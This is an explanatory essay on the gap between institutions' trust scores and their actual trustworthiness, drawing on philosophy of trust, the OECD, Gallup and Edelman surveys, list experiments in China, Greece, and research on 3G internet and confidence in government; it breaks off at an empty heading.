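# Raising Institutions' Trust Scores Versus Making Institutions Trustworthy

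## What is the difference between being trusted and being trustworthy?

Trust in institutions is people's willingness to rely on governments, courts, companies and similar bodies, or their belief that these bodies will act as they should. The polling company Gallup, the public relations firm Edelman and the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, run well-known surveys of trust. Their trust scores include measures such as the share of people who choose 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. Politicians and executives watch these scores, and a fall usually brings calls to rebuild trust.

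An institution is trustworthy when it is competent, honest and reliable in the matter for which people rely on it, whatever they think of it. A court that decides cases fairly is trustworthy in that role even if most people in the country believe its judges take bribes. The difference matters in practice because an institution can raise its trust score by improving its work or its messages, and people can't tell from the score alone which it did. Institutions have long used public relations to improve their messages, and AI systems that hold persuasive conversations with large numbers of people may make it easier to raise scores this way.

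### An attitude and a property

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. The attitude belongs to the person who relies on somebody, and the property belongs to the party relied on. An institution therefore has direct control only over its trustworthiness. It can make itself more competent or more honest, but whether anyone then trusts it is up to other people.

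People usually trust a particular person or institution to do a particular thing. Philosophers write this as a three-part relation, "A trusts B to do X". A patient may trust a surgeon to remove an appendix but not to give tax advice. Faulkner (2018), in *Finding Trust in Government*, separates this form from two looser ones: trusting a person in general, without a specific task in mind, and being a trusting person. A pollster who asks only whether somebody trusts the government leaves out the X, so one respondent may be thinking of pensions and another of the prime minister. Faulkner also cites political scientist Peter Nannestad's review of the empirical research, which found that researchers tend to take trust to be whatever their survey questions or experimental games measure, rather than starting from a clear idea of what it is.

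Trust involves risk. Nobody needs to trust someone who is guaranteed to come through, and a person who checks every step of a job is to that extent not trusting whoever does it. Most philosophers also distinguish trust from mere reliance. People are disappointed when an alarm clock they rely on fails, but they may feel betrayed when a friend fails them. Faulkner calls the two attitudes predictive trust, which is little more than a forecast, and affective trust, which includes the expectation that the other party ought to come through. People take both attitudes toward institutions. A taxpayer predicts that the tax office will chase an unpaid bill, while a patient expects a hospital to admit a mistake and would feel wronged if it did not. A survey answer may express either attitude or a mixture of both.

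### O'Neill's argument against more trust as an aim

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that "more trust" is a poor aim, though she considers trust important. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) repeats with approval Confucius's advice that a ruler who cannot keep all three of weapons, food and trust should give up weapons first, then food, and trust last.

O'Neill's argument starts with polls, which record attitudes to whole professions. *What makes a Good Auditor?* cites a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll in which 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, while 18% said so of journalists. In ordinary life people judge more finely. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a 2013 talk, O'Neill suggests that the sensible reply to a question like "Do you trust elementary school teachers?" is "To do what?" She might trust a certain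 teacher to teach a class to read, but not to drive the school minibus. Such a judgement can be bad if it ignores the evidence, whereas nobody counts it as a fault when an attitude does so. Attitudes are therefore easy to survey but a weak guide to who deserves trust. They are no better a guide when many people share them, since, as O'Neill remarks, fifty thousand buyers of a biscuit can be wrong.

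Trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if it is well placed. Misplaced trust benefits the swindler instead. O'Neill's standard example is Bernard Madoff, an American financier whose clients trusted him while he defrauded them. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) recounts that he conned hundreds of people out of billions of dollars and got away with it for almost two decades.

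Whether trust is well placed depends on the other party. O'Neill looks for competence, honesty and reliability, all of which must be present in the matter at hand. She has friends who are competent and honest but so forgetful that she would not give them a letter to post. (In the auditing lecture she adds motivation.) The proper aim is therefore to trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy, and a rise in total trust may bring people closer to that aim or take them further from it.

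An institution in difficulty cannot rebuild trust itself, because trust is given by other people. It should instead be trustworthy and provide evidence of this that ordinary people can use. O'Neill's example is the shop where she buys her socks, which takes them back and refunds her without asking questions. The offer is good evidence because it leaves the shop vulnerable to losing money if its socks are bad.

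The argument does not depend on whether trust is in decline. O'Neill treated the decline as a fact in the auditing lecture and doubted it in the 2013 talk. But the argument is limited to what trust is worth "to the person who gives it". Other people may gain from a citizen's trust even when that citizen has poor grounds for it, and Faulkner lists wider benefits that social scientists have claimed for trust, including economic growth and lower corruption. Anyone who wants to raise trust for those benefits has to say who gains and who carries the risk. O'Neill also concedes that trustworthiness is much harder to establish than trust, because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. This partly explains why the trust figures get the attention.

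### Hardin's account: trust as a belief about incentives

In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the American political scientist Russell Hardin reaches a similar preference by a different argument. He held that much of what people call trust is "encapsulated interest". I trust you in some matter when I believe you have your own interest in looking after my interests in that matter, usually because you want our relationship to continue. On this account, a regular customer trusts the local garage because they believe the owner wants them back next year and so has an interest in making sure their brakes work.

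O'Neill and Hardin would mostly give the same advice to two people who deal with each other often, but they disagree about institutions. On O'Neill's account, a citizen dealing with a tax office needs to know whether it calculates correctly, tells the truth and keeps its word. This is difficult but possible to learn indirectly, for instance from inspectors' reports or the results of appeals. On Hardin's account, the citizen needs grounds for believing that the officials have an interest in attending to this citizen's interests. But the officials have never met the citizen and have no relationship to preserve, and hardly anyone outside the office knows what its staff stand to gain or lose. Hardin accepted the consequence, writing in a line that Faulkner quotes from the book that trust in government is "conceptually and epistemologically impossible" for most citizens of large modern societies.

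*Government without trust* (Hardin, 2013) suggests that falling trust in government may not be the symptom of a major problem, because a globalised economy depends less on state control and people therefore have less need to trust the state. *Whom Can We Trust?* (Cook, Levi and Hardin) goes further and recommends a degree of distrust, because sceptical citizens keep officials responsive, provided that institutions are open enough for citizens to see what is going on. It also warns that deep and widespread distrust can do real damage to cooperation.

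Hardin's critics think his conclusion is too strong. Faulkner replies that trust need not rest on a calculation of interests, because a citizen can hold officials to what they ought to do, presume they will do it, and so trust them without knowing their incentives. Möllering (2013), in *Trust without knowledge?*, agrees that trust in government may be overrated but thinks that calling it impossible or unnecessary is an overstatement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different objection, that someone who wants to keep a relationship going may look after only those interests of the other party that the other party can see. For example, a bank with good reason to keep its customers might treat them well at the counter but hide a charge in the small print. Hardin could answer that nobody should then trust the bank about charges, since its interests and its customers' do not coincide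 there. O'Neill's test gives the same result more directly, because the bank is not honest.

O'Neill's account is more useful than Hardin's for judging institutions, and it does not have to dismiss most survey answers about government as something other than trust. Hardin's account is still a useful warning that when an institution gains as much from looking trustworthy as from being trustworthy, its incentives give people no reason to expect that it is.

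### Warranted trust

Philosophers of science call the kind of trust that O'Neill recommends "warranted trust". Intemann (2024), in *Value transparency and promoting warranted trust in science communication*, holds that non-experts have warranted trust in experts to the extent that they have good reasons to believe the experts are in a position to know, follow reliable standards, are honest, and have good will towards the people their work affects. Intemann allows that these conditions can also apply to research teams and organisations.

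However, good reasons can mislead. A saver may check a fund manager's records with care and still be fooled by an expert forgery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would call this saver's trust justified, because it rests on good evidence, but not well-grounded, because the manager is dishonest. In *Well-Ordered Science and Public Trust in Science*, Irzık and Kurtulmus say that trust is warranted only if the trusted party is trustworthy and the trust rests on good evidence of that trustworthiness. Suppose a scientist tells a member of the public that a claim is true. For the listener's trust to be warranted, the scientist must believe the claim and report it honestly, and the claim must come from reliable research. The listener must take the scientist's word as a reason to believe the claim, and must have good reasons to think that the research was reliable and the report honest.

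Evidence matters even when trust turns out well. Irzık and Kurtulmus observe that somebody who chose at random whom to trust would not have placed that trust well, even if the person chosen proved trustworthy. A saver who picks a fund manager by tossing a coin may find an honest one, but could just as easily have picked Madoff. The saver also has no way of noticing if the honest manager becomes dishonest next year, whereas trust based on evidence can change when the facts change.

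Undue trust is trust higher than the institution's trustworthiness supports. The saver with the forged records has undue trust, while the saver with the coin strictly does not, because the manager deserves the money, though that saver's trust is still unwarranted. If these two and a third saver, who has sound evidence about an honest manager, rated their trust from 0 to 10, all three might answer 8.

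Low trust can also be reasonable. Irzık and Kurtulmus imagine a cautious person asking three people whether to put all her money into a new company. All three say yes. The first knows nothing about investment, so the advice is worthless. The second is an expert who enjoys risk, so she has reason to follow the advice only in part. The third is an expert who is as cautious as she is, so it makes sense for her to invest everything. They call the trust that the risk-loving expert merits "basic" and the trust that the cautious expert merits "enhanced". The same difference arises when public bodies weigh one kind of error against another, as a regulator does when it decides how much evidence of harm justifies banning a chemical. Someone who accepts that the regulator is competent and honest may still have good reason to withhold some trust, because they would have weighed the errors differently.

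### Four combinations

Since trust and trustworthiness can vary separately, there are four ways for them to combine.

| | People trust | People distrust |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy** | A shop refunds unwanted socks without questions, and its customers buy there with confidence. | A careful new dentist has an empty waiting room because the previous dentist was a bad one. |
| **Untrustworthy** | A friendly mechanic bills for parts that never went into the car, and customers recommend the garage. | A friend always forgets to post letters, and nobody hands that friend a letter. |

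Trusting the untrustworthy mechanic and distrusting the trustworthy dentist both do harm. Madoff's clients made the first mistake on a larger scale. O'Neill's example of the second is the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Some parents in Britain and Germany refused it because they wrongly believed it was more dangerous than measles, which put other people's children at risk as well as their own. Not relying on the forgetful friend is a kind of success, because people have judged the friend correctly and saved themselves trouble, though a pollster would record their answer as low trust.

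The same change in a trust score can have very different causes. Suppose a town has a good clinic that 60% of residents trust and a bad one that 40% trust, for an average of 50%. If the bad clinic hires better doctors and earns the trust of 60%, the average rises to 60%. If it wins that trust by spending the money on advertising instead, the average also rises to 60%, but more patients now go to a bad clinic. If a newspaper reports on the bad clinic's failings and trust in it drops to 20%, the average falls to 40%, but patients are safer than they were at the start.

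### Goodhart's law

Trust scores can still be useful, since a sudden fall in trust in one hospital may be the earliest sign that something has gone wrong there. Problems arise when somebody tries to raise the score. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. When money or careers depend on a figure, people look for the easiest way to change it, which may do little for what it was supposed to track. O'Neill points to schools, where rewards for test results have distorted the education that the tests were meant to assess.

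Governments and companies already talk about restoring trust as a goal in itself, and survey scores are a convenient way to measure their success. What happens if a higher score becomes the goal?

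## What do the OECD, Edelman and Gallup surveys measure?

Raising a trust score means changing the answers that one or two thousand people in a country give to a short question. The OECD, Gallup and Edelman ask different questions and use different cutoffs for what counts as trust, so they can report very different figures for the same government.

### The OECD Trust Survey

The OECD first ran its Trust Survey in 2021 and has repeated it every two years. The third wave covered 33 member countries, not including the United States, and five candidate countries. Most of the fieldwork took place between September and November 2025. Transparency International New Zealand's *Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions* (2026) reports that the results came out on 30 June 2026 and gives a New Zealand sample size of 2,004.

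Respondents answer the question "how much do you trust the national government?" on a scale from 0 for "not at all" to 10 for "completely". The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), the main chapter of the results, counts answers of 6 to 10 as "high or moderately high" trust, 5 as neutral, and 0 to 4 as low or no trust. On average across the member countries, 40% of people answered in the top band and 43% in the bottom band, while 15% chose 5 and 1% did not know. These averages weight each country equally, regardless of population. The share in the top band ranges from 22% in France to 62% in Switzerland. In the 18 countries with figures for all three waves, the average share in the top band has changed little since the survey began, from 43.2% in 2021 to 40.8% in 2023 and 42.7% in 2025.

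The OECD asks the same question about other institutions. The armed forces (66%), the police (63%) and the courts (54%) score higher than national governments, while parliaments (37%) and political parties (26%) score lower. The OECD suggests that this ranking can be a sign of "skeptical trust", in which citizens judge each institution against what they expect of it, and does not treat it as a failure of democracy.

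The OECD also defines trust in terms of expectations, as a person's belief that another person or institution "will act consistently with their expectation ...". Respondents decide what counts as positive behaviour, so two people who agree about everything a government has done can give different answers because one expected more. The question also doesn't specify what the institution is being trusted to do, which O'Neill would ask, although the OECD asks more specific questions elsewhere in the survey.

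In most countries, the polling company Ipsos recruited respondents online and used quotas to make the sample resemble the adult population on chosen characteristics. (Mexico's statistical office interviewed people in person, but only in urban areas.) A quota sample that matches the population in age and region can still differ from it in other ways, for instance because people who sign up to answer surveys may be more or less trusting than people who never do.

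Small changes in wording can also affect scores. Japan's score for national government rose by 22 percentage points between 2021 and 2025, but in that period the OECD changed the Japanese question because so many people had given neutral answers or none. It replaced a phrase meaning "central government" with one meaning roughly "the state's administrative bodies". Someone who dislikes the prime minister may think better of the ministries, and the published figures don't show how much of the rise came from the new phrase.

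### Gallup's two surveys

Gallup has asked Americans about their institutions since 1973. Its interviewers read out a list of institutions in random order and ask "how much confidence you, yourself, have in each one". The answers are "a great deal", "quite a lot", "some" and "very little". For the latest round, *June Wave 1* (2026), they interviewed 1,001 adults by telephone between 1 and 15 June. They dialled random numbers, so the sample does not depend on who has joined an online panel. Gallup reports a margin of error of ±4 percentage points.

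Gallup's published score is the percentage of respondents who give one of the top two answers. Small business scored 67%, the military 61%, the police 45%, the Supreme Court 27%, television news 14% and Congress 9%. The score leaves out people who answer "some", though they are the largest group for many institutions. For banks, 28% gave one of the top two answers, 44% said "some" and 26% said "very little", so counting "some" as confidence would raise the score from 28% to 72%.

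The headline figure in Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* is the average score of 14 institutions that Gallup has rated every year since 1993. In June 2026 the average was 27%, one point above the record low of 2023. Half of the institutions are public bodies, such as Congress, the police and the public schools, and half are private, including banks, newspapers, trade unions and organised religion. Gallup describes the average as a barometer of national confidence, which seems fair. People rely on churches, banks and the army for different things, so the average cannot be a judgement about whether a particular institution deserves trust for a particular task.

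Gallup's separate World Poll has covered more than 140 countries since 2006. Gallup's *Global Confidence in Institutions* (2026) finds no worldwide decline in confidence over those 20 years. Confidence in courts, banks, elections and the military has risen in the median country, and confidence in national governments is about where it started. The United States, Britain and France are exceptions, because confidence in many of these institutions has fallen there.

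One result from Gallup's World Poll suggests that high trust in a government doesn't necessarily mean it governs well. In 2025, median confidence in the national government was 62% in autocracies, 47% in liberal democracies and 41% in electoral democracies, which hold elections but have weaker checks on power or weaker civil liberties. Gallup took these categories from the V-Dem Institute, which rates countries on their elections and freedoms. But median confidence in the honesty of elections was higher in liberal democracies (64%) than in autocracies (47%).

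### The Edelman Trust Barometer

Edelman, the world's largest public relations company, published the 26th annual edition of its Trust Barometer, *Trust Amid Insularity*, in 2026. It surveyed 33,938 people online in 28 countries, at least 1,200 in each, in October and November 2025, with quotas for age, gender and region. Respondents rated "how much you trust that institution to do what is right" from 1 to 9, and Edelman counts 6 to 9 as trust.

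The company then builds its Trust Index by averaging four percentages, for trust in business, non-governmental organisations (NGOs), media and government. Across the 28 countries these were 64%, 58%, 54% and 53%, which gives an index of 57. China and the United Arab Emirates share the top score of 80, and Japan is last with 38. Edelman labels a score below 50 "distrust", a score from 50 to 59 "neutral" and anything higher "trust". The average can hide large differences in trust between institutions. South Africa's index of 54 is neutral, but 69% of South African respondents trust business and 33% trust the government.

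Only 35% of Kenyans and 39% of Nigerians use the internet, and Edelman warns that its online respondents in countries with low internet use tend to be younger, richer and more urban than the population. This probably raises those countries' scores, because richer people report more trust. In Nigeria the index is 85 among the quarter of respondents with the highest incomes and 59 among the quarter with the lowest.

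A translation error also affected Edelman's French questionnaire, which asked about "authorities in general" instead of "government in general" from 2021 to 2023. When staff discovered the mistake, they built a statistical model to predict how French respondents would have answered the correct question, and replaced the three years of data with the model's predictions. In tests, the model correctly classified 89% of respondents as trusting or not trusting the government. Edelman documents the correction in its appendix, but the French trend mixes three years of estimates with real answers from other years.

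The publisher's business is a more common reason for suspicion. *Trust, truth and 'organized lying'* (2025), a book chapter from the London School of Economics, argues that Edelman presents its data to portray a world of broken government, divided societies and fearful citizens, and then offers business as the rescuer. The crisis persists from one edition to the next, and Edelman, a public relations company, stands to gain from it. The charge of "organised lying", a term from critical scholarship, refers to this way of presenting survey data and does not require that anybody made up the numbers.

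On its web page for the Barometer, Edelman (2026) argues that people are withdrawing into small circles of others like themselves, which holds back economic and social progress, and that the report offers a way to restore trust and cooperation. Edelman thinks employers are best placed to lead this work because respondents rate them highest at it. It ends the page by offering to help companies "bridge the gap".

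The 2026 edition fits the pattern that the critics describe, but it still contains useful data, and Edelman publishes enough about its method for outsiders to find the weak points. One weak point is the word "business", which doesn't distinguish small companies from large ones. In the United States, 54% of Edelman's respondents trust business to do what is right, compared with 39% for government. Gallup asks separately about small business, which scores 67%, and big business, which scores 17%. Much of the trust Edelman reports may therefore be trust in small businesses, so its figure is weak support for the idea that people look to large corporations for leadership.

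Edelman and the OECD both asked about government in autumn 2025, using online quota samples in each of the countries below.

| Share who trust the government | OECD (6 to 10 on a 0 to 10 scale) | Edelman (6 to 9 on a 1 to 9 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 42% | 59% |
| Netherlands | 39% | 57% |
| South Korea | 51% | 50% |
| Spain | 43% | 35% |
| France | 22% | 30% |

Spain and Sweden are level in the OECD's survey and 24 points apart in Edelman's. The difference in scales cannot explain this gap alone, since a more generous scale should raise both countries' scores. The rest of the gap could come from the words "to do what is right", from what people in each language understand by "government", or from differences between the panels of respondents. A minister in either country could cite whichever survey was more favourable.

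### Party loyalty

Answers to even a perfectly worded question reflect more than the institution's conduct. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president in January 2025, and Gallup interviewed its next sample that June. Gallup's *Democrats' Confidence in U.S. Institutions Sinks to New Low* tracks average confidence in nine institutions, including the military, banks, newspapers and organised religion. It rose by nine points among Republicans, to 37%, fell by five points among Democrats, to 26%, and barely changed among independents. The national average stayed at 28%, so it didn't show these partisan shifts.

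Confidence in the presidency, which is not one of the nine institutions, swung much further, rising 73 points among Republicans and falling 58 among Democrats. But confidence in the police also rose 18 points among Republicans and fell 16 among Democrats, although most American police officers work for cities and counties and do not answer to the president. Gallup concluded that confidence may depend less on how well an institution does its job than on who has power over it. The gap between the parties across the nine institutions was 11 points in 2025 and 13 a year later.

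Some of this may be reasonable. A voter who shares a new president's priorities has more reason to rely on the departments the president directs, much as Irzık and Kurtulmus's cautious investor has more reason to follow an equally cautious adviser. That argument works for the military, which takes orders from the president, but it is much harder to apply to a local police force or a bank.

The same thing happens outside the United States. According to the OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026), 54% of people who voted for a party in power, or would have, trust the national government, compared with 28% of everyone else. For the civil service, which is supposed to serve every government, the difference is 15 points. In the 17 countries with data from all three waves, this gap was 10 points in 2021. It grew because trust fell from 47% to 42% among people who had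 not backed the government, while it hardly changed among the government's supporters.

Trust in the national government is also lower among people with concerns about their household's finances (35%) than among those without them (53%). A government's economic record may have caused some of those concerns, but others could come from a divorce or a failed business.

### Hidden distrust

Respondents may also say that they trust a government when they do not. This matters most for China, because Chinese officials like to quote Western surveys in which their government comes first. A fact-check by the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia, *Is China’s government the most trusted in the world?*, judged that claim misleading. Edelman reported that 91% of Chinese respondents trusted their government in 2022, 89% in 2023 and 86% in 2026. But it does not ask them whether the government is competent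 or honest, because it avoids questions that might break local law.

Researchers try to uncover hidden distrust with list experiments. They divide respondents at random into two groups and give the first a short list of people or organizations. The second group gets the same list with "the central government" added. Respondents report only how many items on their list they trust, not which ones, so no individual reveals an opinion about the government. If the average is 2.0 in the first group and 2.7 in the second, about 70% of people trust the government.

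*Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) reports a list experiment with 1,602 Chinese internet users in 2018. The short list consisted of neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users and the police. When asked directly, 90.4% of respondents said they trusted the central government, but the list experiment's estimate was 76.7%. For local government the figures were 72.3% and 67%, so people seem to hide less distrust of local officials.

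Other list experiments have found gaps of different sizes between direct answers and the list. Nicholson and Huang report that Wenfang Tang found a gap of only 4 points in face-to-face interviews with a national sample in 2012 and 2013, while Li, Shi and Zhu found 28 points in an online sample. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, found 16 to 22 points. The method is noisy, the samples differ, and Nicholson and Huang think the subject may have become more sensitive since Tang's interviews. A list also doesn't fully hide the sensitive item, because a wary respondent may notice which one the researchers care about.

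Scholars also disagree about why people give false answers. Fear of the state is the obvious reason, and wanting to make a good impression may be another. Nicholson and Huang found that people who adjust their behaviour to impress others were more likely to overstate their trust in the central government. Stockmann, Esarey and Zhang (2018), in *Who is afraid of the Chinese state?*, doubt that fear explains the high scores. Instead of asking about trust, they tested whether people's feelings about the state affected their evaluations of television. Positive feelings did, as one would expect if they were real.

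*In Government We Trust*, by Huang, Intawan and Nicholson, used an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair words about the government with pleasant or unpleasant words. It also found real trust, but this implicit trust was unrelated to the trust the same people stated when asked directly. More educated people and city residents tended to show more implicit trust and state less. These results suggest that the Chinese government is popular, but they cast considerable doubt on the direct survey question as a measure of trust.

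On this evidence, most Chinese people probably do trust their central government, though fewer than say so. How many fewer is too uncertain to rank China against other countries. China would remain far ahead of every European country in the Barometer if 4 points of Edelman's 86% were false, but level with Sweden and the Netherlands if 28 points were. Gallup's 62% figure for autocracies has the same problem, and Gallup says that some people there may not feel free to answer honestly. It adds that the same respondents are much less positive about their elections, which would be odd if fear shaped all their answers.

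A list experiment can only correct for insincere answers. A citizen who has read only censored news may trust the government completely and say so truthfully. The survey then measures that trust accurately, but the government may not deserve it.

Hidden distrust can also mislead researchers about what causes trust. *The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) compares two large face-to-face surveys in China. In one, 37.8% of people said they trusted county or district officials when interviewers asked directly. A list experiment in the other put the figure at 23.4%. In the direct answers, people with health insurance or a pension from the state's welfare programmes were more likely to say they trusted these officials, a link that other researchers had also found and taken as a sign that better services earn trust. In the list experiment, the link disappeared. The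 comparison is imperfect because the surveys took place a year apart with different respondents, but it suggests that some people with welfare benefits had only become more likely to give the safe answer.

### What the OECD's "drivers" can show

The OECD analyses the "drivers" of trust for governments that want to raise their scores. Its survey asks people how likely they think it is that, for example, the government would base a decision on the best available evidence, refuse a harmful request from a corporation, or treat an application for benefits fairly. The OECD then works out which of these opinions correlate with trust. Its model includes 27 of them, according to *Technical details about the data collection and regression analysis*.

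The method is logistic regression, which in simplified form looks like this:

log [ p / (1 − p) ] = a + b₁D₁ + b₂D₂ + … + b₂₇D₂₇ + cX

Here p is the probability that a respondent rates their trust at 6 to 10 rather than 0 to 4. The main model leaves out people who answered 5. D₁ to D₂₇ are the respondent's opinions of how public institutions behave. X stands for personal characteristics, including whether the respondent voted for a party in power and how much they trust other people in general. The constant a differs by country. Each b measures how much more likely trust is among people with a favourable opinion on one point, when everything else in the model is equal.

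The belief that government decisions rest on the best available evidence has one of the strongest links with trust in national government, while satisfaction with everyday services has a much weaker link. Trust in local government is most strongly linked to the belief that residents can voice their opinions on decisions that affect their community. People who think this is more likely are six percentage points more likely to trust their local government.

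Every D in the equation is an opinion, and the model includes no data on how often a government used evidence or how many benefit applications it decided fairly. Suppose one government starts to commission proper studies before it legislates, and another runs a television campaign about how carefully it studies policies. If both persuade the same number of people that they use evidence, the OECD's data for the two countries will look the same.

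The analysis also cannot show that the opinions produce the trust. Few citizens ever see the evidence behind a government decision, so when asked whether the government uses good evidence, many probably answer from their general feeling about the government. In that case, trust produces the opinion. The two questions are also close in meaning, so a strong link between them is hardly surprising. The OECD defines trust as a belief that an institution will behave well, and its drivers of trust are mostly beliefs that institutions will behave well in particular situations.

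The OECD's *The public governance drivers and personal characteristics shaping trust in public institutions* acknowledges that such an analysis "cannot determine whether the drivers cause trust to rise". The equivalent annex to the OECD's 2024 report gives several reasons: trust may itself help an institution to work better, opinions about different aspects of government tend to be correlated, and things that the survey does not measure may affect trust.

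Comparing results over time does not remove the difficulty, because it still compares one set of opinions with another, and a scandal or a change of government could shift both at once. The OECD looked at countries where trust in the national government had changed by at least four points between 2023 and 2025 and calculated how much of that change was associated with changes in the drivers. The share was 40% or more in most of these countries but 23% in Spain, where some opinions had moved in the opposite direction to trust.

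The main chapter is less careful in its advice. It tells governments that "improving perceptions about long-term policymaking will have more impact on trust" in national governments and parliaments than improving everyday services would. Read literally, this recommends changing what people think about policymaking, which a government can do with better policies or better publicity. The advice on artificial intelligence is similarly ambiguous. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that more than four in ten people think AI could improve public services or cut their cost, but fewer are confident that governments will provide proper safeguards. The chapter recommends investing in communicating the benefits and addressing the concerns, which could mean providing safeguards or just reassuring people.

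Edelman makes a stronger claim on weaker evidence. Its Trust Index is 49 among people on low incomes, but 67 among low-income people who say that institutions are doing well at bringing distrustful groups together. Edelman calls the 18-point difference a "trust boost" from doing this work well. But the people who say this may simply think well of institutions in general.

The OECD explains the purpose of such surveys better in its foreword, where it writes that a perception survey is valuable because "it captures how government action is received and interpreted by the people", compared with what they expected. It complements performance indicators, which help governments measure how their systems work in practice. A ministry can use a survey to learn whether the public has noticed shorter hospital waits, but it has to check the hospitals' records to find out whether the waits are shorter.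 The results can differ, as the OECD acknowledges in the case of Greece, where trust has lagged behind improvements in the economy and in public administration.

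## How closely does measured trust follow what institutions do?

Greece has done well by most economic measures in recent years. Unemployment fell from 16% in 2020 to 8.5% in 2025. The OECD adds that growth has beaten the euro area average since 2021, that incomes have risen, most of all for the poorest households, and that officials now process new pensions far faster. Yet the share of Greeks who trust their national government fell from 32% in 2023 to 24% in 2025, according to the Greek news site ot.gr. The average across the 38 countries in the survey rose from 39% to 40%.

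### Greece's recovery and the lag explanation

The OECD's explanation is that perceptions lag behind reality, especially in countries where repeated crises have done lasting damage to trust. Greek history partly supports this. In 2004, more than half of Greeks told Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, that they tended to trust their government. A depression then cut the country's output by a quarter and raised unemployment to 27%. Trust fell to 7% in 2012. It has only partly recovered since, peaking at no more than 37% in 2015 and 2020, compared with an average of 44% before 2008.

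The collapse to 7% is good evidence that trust follows performance when performance fails badly enough. The 2004 peak fits this pattern less well, because Greek governments had for years reported smaller budget deficits than they were running, and the public learned the full extent only in 2009. Some of the trust in 2004 was therefore undeserved, and part of the later fall corrected it.

But a lag is a poor explanation for the most recent fall. If people are slow to notice improvements, trust should rise late or stay flat for a while, not drop eight points while conditions get better, unless people are still reacting to something bad.

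Greeks may instead have been judging their government on matters other than the economy. Between 2023 and 2025, ot.gr reports, the share who believed that the government uses evidence in its decisions fell from 37% to 30%, and confidence that public bodies use personal data legitimately fell from 45% to 39%. These are opinions, but a general dislike of the government does not easily explain their decline, because some other opinions improved. The share who expected the government to refuse a corporation's harmful request rose by five points, and people who had recently used public services became more satisfied with the speed of service and the competence of staff.

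Greeks also had a grievance over the Tempi rail crash, which killed 57 people in 2023. In early 2025 hundreds of thousands of them protested over the handling of the investigation. Someone who thinks the state ran an unsafe railway and then failed to investigate itself has reason to distrust it even if unemployment falls. If many Greeks reasoned this way, trust did follow performance, but in an area missing from the OECD's list of improvements.

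Another possibility is that many households did not benefit from the recovery. About four in ten Greeks name poverty and inequality among the country's three most important problems. The gap in trust between people with and without money worries is also wider in Greece, at 27 points against an OECD average of 18.

The Greek figures cannot show which explanation is right, because the economy, the news and the government's conduct were all changing at once. To find out what affects trust, researchers need cases where only one of these changed.

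### Mobile internet and hidden corruption

The spread of mobile internet comes close to such a case, since expanding network coverage does not by itself make a government more corrupt. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, studied how confidence in governments changed as third-generation (3G) phone networks expanded. 3G was the first mobile technology that let people browse the web freely and watch videos on their phones. They combined maps of network coverage with Gallup World Poll interviews of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries, from 2008 to 2017.

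Networks reached some regions years before others. This allowed a comparison between the change in confidence where coverage grew quickly and the change over the same years where it grew slowly, a method that economists call difference-in-differences. In simplified form, the model is:

confidence = γ × coverage + region effect + year effect + controls

Coverage is the share of a region's population within reach of a 3G signal, from 0 to 1. The region effect accounts for permanent differences between regions, and the year effect accounts for shocks that hit the whole world. The controls include income, unemployment and whether the country is a democracy. For confidence in the national government, Guriev and colleagues estimated γ at −0.063, so a region that went from no coverage to full coverage would lose 6.3 percentage points of confidence. Coverage in the average region grew by 0.39 over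 the decade, which implies a loss of 2.5 points from an average level of 51%. In rural areas the loss was 3.5 points.

Several checks suggest that the networks caused the fall. In regions where more than half the population gained coverage in a single year, approval of the government fell just afterwards and had not been falling before. Older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but very little internet, had no such effect. An analysis using lightning, which damages phone equipment and so slows the building of networks in stormy places, found a larger fall.

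Confidence in the local police did not change, so people had not become gloomier about authority in general either. Guriev and colleagues had expected the police result, because people can see how their local police behave without going online.

What people found online mattered more than being online. In countries that censor the internet, 3G brought more people online but had no effect on approval of the government. Where the internet was free but the state controlled newspapers and television, the effect was strongest. And in the eight countries with the least corruption, among them Denmark, Japan and Switzerland, approval rose as the networks spread. Citizens there may have learned that their own government compared well with others. (The result survives if the next five cleanest countries join the group, but disappears with the addition of the United States, which ranks fourteenth.)

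The researchers also tested whether people's views of their government followed real corruption, and found that they did so more closely in regions with 3G coverage. They measured corruption with an index based on how much space analysts at the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, gave to it in their reports on each country. In regions with full 3G coverage, a typical increase in the index (one standard deviation) lowered the share of people who thought their government was clean by 2.9 percentage points. In regions without coverage, the drop was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

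Mobile internet therefore improved discrimination, the difference between the trust people give to good performers and to bad ones, while lowering average trust. When people in one of the more corrupt countries found out what their government had been doing all along and confidence slipped by two or three points, a minister there might have wrongly concluded that the government was doing worse.

Some of the fall may still have been undeserved. Guriev and colleagues describe how supporters of Jair Bolsonaro spread false stories on WhatsApp during Brazil's 2018 election, but they had no data to measure the effect of such stories. In the more corrupt countries, 3G lowered people's belief that their government was clean even when the index recorded no corruption. The researchers think the analysts had missed incidents that people saw online, which is plausible, but growing cynicism would look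 the same in the data. In Europe, governing parties lost votes as 3G networks expanded, and only populist parties gained. If voters had only become better informed about their governments, other opposition parties should have gained too.

In the same data, a one-percentage-point rise in a country's unemployment rate went with a fall of about one point in a combined measure of approval. At that rate, the drop in Greek unemployment since 2020 should have raised approval of the government by seven or eight points. This is only a correlation, averaged over more than a hundred countries, but it shows how far Greece has recently been from the usual pattern.

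### Uncensored news in Beijing

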